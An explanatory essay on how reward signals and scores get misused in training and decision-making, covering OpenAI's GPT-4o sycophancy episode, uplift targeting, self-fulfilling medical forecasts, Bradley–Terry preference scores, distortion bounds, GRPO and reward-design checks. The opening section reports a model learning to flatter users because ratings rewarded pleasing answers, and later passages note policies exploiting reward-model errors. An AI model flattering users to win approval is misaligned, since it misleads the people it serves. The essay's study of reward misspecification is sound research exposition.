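OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An answer written during training has no ratings yet, so the reward presumably has to predict them, though OpenAI doesn't describe how. The ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a person can give a thumbs-up because an answer is useful or because it is pleasant to hear, just as a success detector can give a high score because the drawer is open or because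 the gripper is in the way.

OpenAI doesn't blame the shift on user feedback alone, and it doesn't estimate how much feedback contributed. Its early assessment was that several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" when combined. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI says only that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), more directly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

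Changes that are harmless on their own could combine to cause harm. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.12 higher. The honest answer still leads by 0.08 if only one signal is added, but if both are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 and training pushes the model toward it.

OpenAI's tests before release had the same weakness as the reward. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. The results were good, as one would expect from a model that had learned to please. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went with the users' ratings, a decision it has since called wrong.

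### A hundred gifts

So far, the forecasts have been about the right action but the wrong event. A company that wants to keep its customers has the opposite problem. It may care only about whether they stay, but a forecast of who will leave doesn't identify which customers a gift would persuade to stay.

Suppose a company has 100 gifts and three groups of 100 customers.

| Group | Leave without a gift | Leave with a gift | Customers saved by 100 gifts |
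|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy | 80% | 79% | 1 |
| Undecided | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Loyal | 2% | 2% | 0 |

A company that ranks customers by their risk of leaving sends all 100 gifts to the unhappy group and saves one customer. Sending the same gifts to the undecided group would save 15. At $10 per gift, each customer saved costs $1,000 in the first case and about $67 in the second.

Using the probability of staying with a gift would be a mistake too, even though it describes what happens if the company acts. It is highest for the loyal customers, at 98%, and gifts to them save nobody. For one customer, the company can compare the probability of staying with and without a gift and choose the higher. When gifts are limited, it has to compare customers, and then the quantity that counts is the difference:

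effect of the gift = P(leaves without it) − P(leaves with it)

Marketers use "uplift" for the difference an action makes, and statisticians call it a treatment effect. Like an advantage in reinforcement learning, it subtracts what would have happened anyway.

The ranking changes again if customers are worth different amounts. If each unhappy customer brings in $2,000 and each undecided one $100, saving one unhappy customer is worth more than saving 15 undecided ones. Aurélie Lemmens, a marketing researcher quoted by the Rotterdam School of Management, therefore argues for targeting customers by the extra profit an offer brings, not by their risk of leaving.

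### Experiments on whom to target

Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested the usual practice of targeting the customers most likely to leave. She ran two field experiments, one at a mobile phone company and one at a membership organization. Retention offers were assigned at random, so comparing similar customers with and without an offer showed how much it changed their behavior. The customers most likely to leave weren't necessarily the best to target. Choosing customers by their estimated response to the offer would have prevented more departures than choosing them by risk.

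An offer can also drive people away. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Retention Plans Don't Work* discusses a study by Ascarza, Raghuram Iyengar and Martin Schleicher in which a company recommended cheaper phone plans to its customers. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who got a recommendation left, compared with 6% of those who got none. The researchers suggested that the message had reduced customers' inertia and drawn attention to their past usage. A risk model can't predict this effect, because it forecasts what customers do when nobody contacts them.

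Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied an experiment that tested reminders to renew financial aid applications among over 53,000 college students. In one year, 37% of students filed early without a reminder, and reminding everyone raised this by 6.4 percentage points.

If a college could remind only half of its students, picking those least likely to file would be counterproductive. Reminders worked best on students with a middling chance of filing, perhaps because the most reliable students would have filed anyway and the least likely ones had obstacles that a message couldn't remove. The researchers estimated that their preferred way of choosing half the students would achieve around 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for choosing half at random.

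### Forecasts that stay accurate by doing harm

Doctors often use survival forecasts to help decide on treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that using forecasts this way can harm patients even while the forecasts still appear accurate.

One example is radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, but their tumors also respond better to radiation. If doctors withhold radiation from patients who are predicted to die soon, because they expect it to cause side effects for little gain, they withhold it from the patients it would help most.

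Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumors and has always treated everyone. After six months, 40% of the fast group and 60% of the slow group are alive, and a model learns to predict these rates exactly. The hospital then stops treating patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%. Survival in the fast group drops to 20%, so 20 more of every 100 such patients die.

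A common measure of accuracy is the chance that the model gives a higher forecast to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rose from 60% before the change to 71% after, because the decision based on the model's forecast made the fast group's outcomes worse.

A calibration check would catch the problem at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But if the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the prediction drops to 20%, which is calibrated and looks like an even stronger reason not to treat these patients. Because the hospital no longer treats them, it has also stopped collecting the data that would show that treatment helps.

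Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it was useless for their decisions. If 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival survived before doctors used the model, and 40% still do, then decisions based on the forecast haven't changed that group's survival. A helpful model should usually become miscalibrated, because patients with poor forecasts do better than predicted.

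The doctors needed two forecasts for each patient, one with treatment and one without. In the fast group these are 40% and 20%, which makes the choice easy.

### When risk is the better guide

Estimating an effect is harder than estimating a risk. Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without a gift, so the estimate is usually the difference between two predictions, and it contains the errors of both. A company also has years of records about which customers left, but it may not have run an experiment to measure the effect of gifts.

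Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) argue in *Causal Classification* that predicting the outcome can lead to better decisions than estimating the effect of acting. The effect is the right quantity for the decision, but a noisy estimate of it can rank people less accurately than a precise estimate of the outcome.

Suppose a gift prevents a tenth of departures, whatever the customer's risk. It lowers an 80% risk to 72% and a 30% risk to 27%, so its effects are 8 points and 3 points. Suppose also that each predicted probability has an independent error of about 5 points. Comparing the two effects requires four predictions, each customer's risk with and without the gift, and their errors combine to about 10 points, twice the gap between the effects. If the errors follow a bell curve, a company that ranks by estimated effect puts the two customers in the wrong order 31% of the time. A company that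 ranks by risk almost never does, because the risks are 50 points apart.

This works because the effect of acting rises with the risk. In the earlier example with the unhappy and undecided customers, the effect falls as the risk rises, so a more accurate risk model would send the gifts to the wrong people more reliably. Fernández-Loría and Provost find that predicting outcomes does best when outcomes and effects are strongly related and when there is little data on what happens under one of the two choices. Moving the cutoff for acting can also correct part of the bias. In a real advertising application, models that predicted outcomes did well at choosing whom to target.

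Someone still has to know or test how the effect of acting varies with risk, though. A modest experiment may be enough, because estimating the average effect among low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk people takes much less data than estimating it for each person. Athey and colleagues similarly used accurate predictions of which students would file, then relied on an experiment to find that the ones to remind were those with a middling predicted chance of filing.

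## What happens when a preference ranking is treated as an amount of good?

When people choose between two chatbot answers, their choice shows which answer they prefer, but not by how much. Developers fit scores to many such choices and train chatbots to maximize the average score, as though each score were an amount of good.

### What a Bradley–Terry score measures

The usual scores are Bradley–Terry scores, whose differences give the log-odds of people preferring one answer to another.

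The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers fit them. A neural network reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For each recorded choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scores imply for that choice:

−log logistic( score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer )

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. With enough choices between answers A and B, the gap between their scores measures how reliably people prefer A.

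Suppose one edit fixes a typo, and 99% of people prefer the corrected version. The edit raises the score by ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Another edit makes important advice much more useful, but the new version is longer and only 60% of people prefer it. This edit raises the score by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. An optimizer that adds up scores over many prompts would give up eleven improvements of the second kind, which add about 4.5 in total, for one typo fix.

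Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a similar example. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error, and accurate health information to dangerous advice, so correcting the spelling and correcting the advice can get the same score. They also note that most data sets contain only one choice for each pair of answers, so the network has to infer how reliable a preference is from choices between other answers.

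If everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so no finite gap fits best. The final gap depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

### Exchange rates and gambles

Scales that rank answers identically can still set different exchange rates between improvements. The table measures each edit's gain over an even split.

| Scale | Typo fix | Contested improvement | Improvements given up for one typo fix |
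|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.10 | About 5 |
| Log-odds | 4.6 | 0.41 | About 11 |
| Odds | 98 | 0.5 | 196 |

People's choices don't favor any of these exchange rates over the others. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of language models in which some errors cost more than others, has to pick one. It fits Bradley–Terry scores to judgments about the test questions and sets the cost of a wrong answer at

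cost = 2 × exp( question's score − median score )

A wrong answer on the median question therefore subtracts 2 from the score, while a right answer adds 1. If the fitted model gives a 99% probability that a question ranks above the median one, a wrong answer on it subtracts 198. The paper acknowledges that the comparisons can't determine the absolute unit, so the 2 is a modeling choice.

The scale also determines which risks are worth taking. Maximizing the average score favors gambles among good answers, as it does with a classifier's log-odds, regardless of people's own attitude to risk.

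For poor answers, the optimizer avoids risk instead of seeking it. Suppose one style of answer beats a standard answer 10% of the time on every prompt, for an average score of −2.2. A second style wins 0.5% of the time on half the prompts and 60% of the time on the rest, for an average score of −2.4. The optimizer chooses the first style because its average score is higher, even though the second wins 30% of comparisons overall.

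### Adding helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers often train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmlessness, then add the two scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on the other. If each score is the log-odds of beating a reference answer, an answer that wins 90% of the time on each quality gets the same total as one that wins 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other.

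| Answer | Sum of scores | Chance of winning on both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 81% |
| 45% and 99% | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | 45% |

The sums are equal, so training does not favor the balanced answer. The last column assumes, as Wang and colleagues do, that judgments of the two qualities are independent.

They replace each score with the logarithm of the probability of beating a reference answer:

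new score = log logistic( score − reference answer's score )

Adding these logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the balanced answer scores higher. The new score also levels off as an answer's chance of beating the reference approaches 100%. If the penalty for changing the model has a weight of 1, raising that chance from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the answer's probability, relative to its initial probability, by about 10 under the old score and 1.01 under the new one.

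In their experiments, training on a single transformed score improved answers more than training on the raw score for the same amount of change to the model. It also reduced the tendency, encouraged by raw scores, to write everything as a list and tell people to consult a professional. Transformed scores again did better when they combined helpfulness and harmlessness.

The new score depends on the choice of reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that." For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the initial model's scores on each prompt. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using raw scores. Bradley–Terry scores can contain a different arbitrary constant for each prompt, so zero has no consistent meaning.

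### When score differences do measure strength

Score differences can measure how strongly people prefer one answer if their judgments are equally noisy in every comparison. Suppose each answer has a true worth u, and people judge the difference between two answers with a random error. Larger differences are harder for the error to reverse. With a suitable distribution of errors,

P(A preferred to B) = logistic( (u(A) − u(B)) / n )

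where n is the size of the noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model in this way. The fitted score is the true worth divided by n, plus a constant. If n is the same everywhere, dividing by it only changes the unit, and the unit of a utility is arbitrary anyway.

But some differences are easier to judge than others, and n is smaller for those. A typo fix worth 0.1 scores 4.6 if n is 0.022, while an improvement worth 1 scores 0.4 if n is 2.5. The argument therefore works best when the comparisons are similar, such as when people with similar instructions choose between summaries of similar articles.

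Scores that predict annotators' preferences well don't necessarily measure only how good the responses are. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who sometimes stop paying attention and fall back on a default, such as choosing the more concise answer or the one with a familiar format. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a default perfectly, but then they partly measure the default. Similarly, when annotators judge regret, the scores measure an advantage.

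The argument also assumes that the variation comes from noise in people's judgments. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, nobody's judgment is noisy, but A still scores 0.41 higher.

### Pooling people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and the other 20% gain 10. Including the information raises utility by an average of 1.2 units per user, but only 20% of users prefer it, so including it scores 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

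They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the other options. (In elections, the Borda rule gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.)

Borda count can go wrong even when the majority agrees with the average utilities. Suppose two groups, making up 60% and 40% of the population, have these utilities for three options.

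| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to both B and C. But B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer had left C out of the data, A would have scored higher than B. That 60% could also make A win by claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 40%.

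Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled choices. They also show that the usual method does recover it if people's departures from the average behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Borda count has an advantage over averaging utilities, since it limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences.

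The same problem arises when developers pool judgments made by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one scoring model on choices of the more helpful answer, one on choices of the more harmless answer, and one on both. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for the helpfulness model and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

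They address this by predicting a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide when the data contain disagreement. Ranking answers by the bottom of this range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4% in the best version. Accuracy at recognizing helpful answers fell only slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst possible loss from learning from comparisons. They define distortion as

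distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the method's result

and take the largest value over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that a number β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably people choose what they like better. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

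(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited people. This is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better option gives no hint of how much better it is.

Their proof uses a population that is easy to reconstruct. With β = 5, suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from option A and 0 from every other option. The other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other option. A then has an average utility of 0.2, and each other option has 0.08. When A is compared with another option, the first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second group chooses the other option 62% of the time. Across the whole population, every pair of options splits almost exactly evenly, so the data don't show which option is A.

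For Bradley–Terry scores, the worst-case loss is between roughly β and β²/4 for large β if the model can change freely. With the usual limit on how far training can move the model, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β. The proof of exponential growth relies on people mostly comparing answers that the initial model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the loss can grow this fast when the compared answers come from the model itself, which is closer to common practice. These bounds are not estimates of how much a real chatbot loses.

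Asking each person more questions could help, since enough repeated choices would reveal that person's utilities. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that for any fixed number of repeated comparisons, two populations can produce the same pattern of choices even though their average utilities rank two options in opposite orders.

### Asking people how much they care

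Whitfill and Slocum prove that a person's choices between answers can be insufficient to determine which chatbot that person prefers, even when nobody else's preferences matter. Suppose one chatbot does better on a medical question and another on a spelling question. Two developers might agree on which answer to each question is better but prefer different chatbots, because one cares more about the medical question and the other cares more about the spelling question. A method that uses only their choices between answers has to pick the same chatbot for both, so one developer gets the chatbot they consider worse.

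One proposal is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 amounts, which took about 6 to 10% longer than only choosing the answer they preferred. A program then fits a score to each answer so that the differences between scores match the amounts.

In one experiment, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favored a model at least as good as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

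The results for a full chatbot were more mixed. Training on amounts predicted the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, and training on choices 51.1%. Weighting each case by the amount people would pay raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on choices did better on differences of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a test against a version of GPT-4, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of comparisons and the model trained on choices won 3.8%, so both were still weak.

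The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already agreed to pay. The payments were also hypothetical, which often leads people to overstate what they would pay. To combine the annotators' answers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by how much those amounts vary. This stops people who name large sums from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

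Other researchers try to learn the strength of preferences from different evidence. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses information already recorded with people's responses, though it also lists ways to ask for preference strength directly, including sliders and questions about which of two choices was easier. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better," and predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. These grades still give only an order, because "much better" may not represent the same difference on every prompt.

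### Picking an answer and training a model

A program needs only the order of several answers to a prompt to pick the best one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes this point about scoring models. Training on the scores also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a model gives three answers equal probability, and the penalty for changing the model has a weight of 1. The table shows the best policy under two sets of scores that rank the answers in the same order.

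| Scores | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | 30% | 33% | 37% |

Both sets of scores are perfectly accurate by the usual test, which measures how often a scoring model scores the better of two answers higher.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a scoring model with perfect accuracy can make training arbitrarily slow. Training barely changes the language model if the scores have low variance among the answers it is likely to give. The time needed to reach a given improvement is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of this variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound tenfold.

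They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another model's scores as the true reward. They trained five scoring models to imitate the true reward and built a sixth that ranked answers perfectly but kept their scores close together. All the models' scores were on the same overall scale. The sixth model's scores had a variance of 0.11, and training the language model on them improved the true reward more slowly than training it on the scores of less accurate models. One of the five trained models had scores with a variance of 0.63, though it correctly ranked only 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers.

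For the first couple of passes through the data, an imitation of the true reward worked better than the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.26. But with longer training, the gains from imitations leveled off sooner and could reverse as the model exploited their errors, so accuracy still matters. After one pass, a measure that combined accuracy and variance predicted the improvement in the true reward better than either did alone.

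According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), some ranking errors do little harm or even help. If a model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one, training can strengthen the mediocre answer first and stall there for a long time. Scoring the mediocre answer too low helps the model move past it. For the same reason, partial credit can slow training if the model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

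Their proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, accuracy measures that accounted for the harm of each error usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted them only weakly.

### Scores that depend on the other answers

Another approach is to score an answer by its rank among several answers to the same prompt. As *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) explains, a score of 5 might be excellent for a hard prompt and mediocre for an easy one. The paper samples 25 answers to a prompt and gives each

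(number of answers it beats + 1) / 26

When a model's 25 answers to a prompt are scored by rank, the best gets 0.96 and the worst gets 0.04. This removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, but an answer's score now depends on the other answers the model wrote. The same answer can get 0.96 among weak alternatives and 0.04 among strong ones. If all 25 answers are dangerous, the least dangerous still gets 0.96. The average is always one half, so it can't show whether the model is improving.

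*RankBuffer* (2026) partly restores a common standard by keeping a list of earlier answers to each prompt, ranked by quality, and placing new answers within it. It matched the strongest ranking methods on four benchmarks with much less judging.

GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, also makes scores relative. As *GRRM* (2026) describes, it samples a group of answers to a prompt and gives each one

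(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Two answers with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and +1, and so do two answers with rewards of 0 and 1. A negligible difference can therefore have the same effect as a large one.

Adding several rewards together before rescaling them can also hide differences between answers. If one of two answers fails both of two tests, the other gets +1 whether it passes one test or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by rescaling each reward separately before adding them. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that the reward with the largest scale can dominate the standard deviation, and uses the correlations between rewards to reduce this effect.

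Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, study cases where the original rewards already depend on the group. Suppose each answer's reward is the share of the group's other answers that it beats. Every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the group's average is always one half. Changing the model cannot raise this average, but GRPO changes the model anyway, because subtracting the average trains it to produce answers that beat the others in the group. In this case, that is probably what the developer wanted.

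The same subtraction can cancel a bonus for variety. If a group has two answers and they differ, both get the same bonus, and subtracting the average removes it. A third of the bonus's intended effect remains in groups of four, and three sevenths remains in groups of eight. The researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters to reproduce the range of human answers to opinion questions, sampling two answers per question. GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time and increased its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to 0.08.

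### Training without Bradley–Terry scores

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, maximizes the probability, rather than the log-odds, of beating a comparison answer. Because a probability can't exceed 1, near-unanimous preferences count for less. In the earlier example, one typo fix is worth about five contested improvements instead of eleven. IPO still doesn't measure how much people care, and its results depend on the comparison answers. In the example with two groups, IPO favors B if the comparison answer is equally likely to be A, B or C, because the average probability of winning is again the Borda count.

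Nash learning compares answers in pairs instead of giving each one a separate score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes its two steps. The first trains a model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people prefer. The second looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example with two groups, that policy always gives A, since 60% of people prefer A to each alternative.

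This approach also works when preferences go in a circle. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same score and so predict an even split for every pair. Nash learning uses the actual preferences and gives each answer a third of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes another method that can represent such circles, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images.

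Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee in Gölz's setting with one comparison per person. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this remains true with the usual penalty for changing the model, as long as Nash learning is compared with policies that stay at least as close to the initial model. However, it doesn't give developers a single number for tracking an answer's quality. It also doesn't account for how much people care, so the college chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant because 80% of users prefer the answer without it.

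A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as low-income students and urban students. The method gives every group the worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

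In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The test used one simulated comparison per person for training and the ratings themselves to measure utility. The developer has to choose the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. The guarantee also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy.

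## Which checks can find the mistake before training?

Most of the failures described so far follow from what a score means and how the optimizer uses it, so a developer can find many of them by reasoning about both before training.

### Five questions to answer in writing

The easiest check is to write down what the score estimates, how far ahead it looks, and whose policy it assumes, meaning who or what acts after the moment of the forecast. The description should also cover the score's scale, whether its zero and the gaps between scores mean anything, and whether the optimizer will add scores up, pick the largest or average them.

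The table gives the answers to these questions for two earlier examples: the step scores Gao and colleagues used to train a math model, and the forecast of which customers will leave a company.

| Question | Step score in a math solution | Customer's risk of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| What does it estimate? | The chance of reaching the right answer | The chance that the customer leaves |
| Under whose policy? | A model that gets eight tries to finish the solution | The company's usual practice, without a gift |
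| How far ahead? | To the end of the solution | To the end of the forecast period |
| On what scale? | 0 to 1, with a meaningful zero | 0 to 1, with a meaningful zero |
| What does the optimizer do? | Adds it up over the steps | Picks the 100 highest |

The answers show both mistakes. The optimizer adds up scores that already estimate how the solution will end, and it picks customers using a forecast that doesn't account for the gift.

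Papers often leave this information out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, its discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

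### What the data leave open

Sometimes nobody can answer the question about scale, because the data don't contain the answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward each kind of data can't detect, even with unlimited examples. They also worked out which changes leave the best policies as they were. A kind of data is good enough for finding the best policy if, for any two rewards R₁ and R₂,

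same data from R₁ and R₂ → same best policies under R₁ and R₂

In other words, every change that the data can't detect has to be a harmless one.

Comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to the reward of every step. In a task that never ends, the constant is harmless because every policy receives it forever. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that, with discounting, adding a constant c is a case of potential-based shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. For c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −2, and shaping adds 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2 to each step's reward.

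The argument fails at the last step because the corridor ends. The goal must have a potential of 0, so proper shaping would give 0.9 × 0 + 2 = 2 for reaching it. The constant gives only 0.2, which is too little to make up for the bonuses the agent loses by finishing. Equal-length comparisons are therefore good enough when training a robot for a task that never ends, such as patrolling forever, but not for one that ends, such as making a delivery.

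A monotone rescaling, which changes the numbers but keeps their order, can also go undetected. Suppose staying in state 3 earns 0.05 per step. Waiting there forever earns 0.5 in total and finishing earns 1, so the agent should finish. Taking the square root of every reward leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but raises 0.05 to 0.22. Waiting forever then earns 2.2, so the agent should wait. If people always choose the single step with more reward, they make the same choices under both rewards. Asking them to compare finishing with six steps of waiting would reveal the change, because waiting earns more only under the rescaled reward.

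But longer clips don't always help. Skalse and colleagues prove that in some environments, error-free comparisons can't detect any rescaling that keeps the order and leaves zero at zero, however long the clips are. People who make mistakes can reveal more, because how often they make them depends on the size of the gap between the clips' rewards. If the mistakes follow the logistic formula exactly and the clips can have any length, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. Comparing a single step with an empty clip recovers even the constant. These are strong assumptions about people, so I wouldn't rely on them to fix the scale of a real reward.

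### Five tests on the corridor

A developer can turn this algebra into tests by building an environment small enough to solve exactly. Each test changes one thing and compares the results before and after.

| Change | What should stay the same | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every score | The best policy | A fitted advantage or a preference score used as a reward |
| Raise the discount factor | The agent still reaches the goal | A value or Q used as a reward |
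| Repeat a useless step | The total doesn't rise | Forecasts of success, or judgments of correctness, added up |
| Lengthen the episode | The time the agent takes to finish | A score that is always positive, such as a classifier's confidence |
| Rescale without changing the order | The agent's choices | A ranking used as an amount |

A true reward can fail the tests of adding a constun or rescaling, because its zero and the gaps between its values have meaning, and changing them changes the task. Failing either test is therefore a warning only if the data don't determine the constant or the scale. For example, no one knows the right constant for a fitted advantage, so if the best policy changes when the constant passes 1/9, that is a reason not to add up the scores.

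Changing the discount factor is an especially useful check because it shows whether a score already includes future rewards. The next table compares agents trained with discount factors of 0 and 0.9 on scores computed with the original discount factor of 0.9.

| Score used as the reward | Trained with 0 | Trained with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | No reason to leave state 1 | Walks to the goal |
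| Q | Walks to the goal | Waits in state 3 |
| Exact optimal advantage | Walks to the goal | Walks to the goal |
| Optimal advantage plus 0.2 | Walks to the goal | Never finishes |

If an agent with a discount factor of 0 still walks to the goal from state 1, the score must already contain information about later rewards. If an agent with a higher discount factor then does worse, the problem is adding the scores up. With Q as the reward, the agent does worse as soon as the discount factor exceeds 0.1.

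The developer can test the effect of repeating a step without solving for the best policy, just by comparing the totals with and without the extra step. Gao and colleagues did this when they padded a solution to the baseball-card problem.

A developer can change the time limit to test how the score affects the length of the episode. An agent given a true reward finishes in three steps whether the limit is 10 or 50, while an agent rewarded with Q finishes on the last step allowed. Adding an early exit, such as the trapdoor in state 1, also helps because the problem with an always-negative score is that it makes the agent quit.

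Varying the time limit can also expose faulty shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the condition on final potentials applies to time limits as well as final states. Suppose state 2 has a mistaken potential of 5 and the program keeps rewarding changes in potential until time runs out. From state 1, finishing totals 0. Being in state 2 when a 10-step limit expires totals 0.9¹⁰ × 5 − 0.81 = 0.93, so the agent loiters. With a 50-step limit, being there at the end totals −0.78, so the agent finishes. A developer who tested only long episodes would miss the error.

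### Scoring good and bad behavior written by hand

Real tasks are usually too large to solve exactly, but a developer can write out a few good and bad runs, add up their rewards and check whether the totals rank the runs as people would. For driving, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers they studied closely gave enough information to calculate both totals. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

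They then checked how often the car could crash before each reward function would score driving below staying parked. Suppose a 10-kilometer trip earns 100 points if the car arrives and −900 if it crashes halfway, and staying parked earns 0. Nine successful trips offset one crash, so driving scores higher on average as long as the car crashes less than about once every 95 kilometers. To raise that threshold to a million kilometers per crash, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points. Checking only the order of the outcomes would miss this problem, because arriving ranks above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing, with either penalty.

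None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' rough estimate for such a driver and still count as acceptable. Real-world safety standards apply to eight of the nine, and the other came from a racing game.

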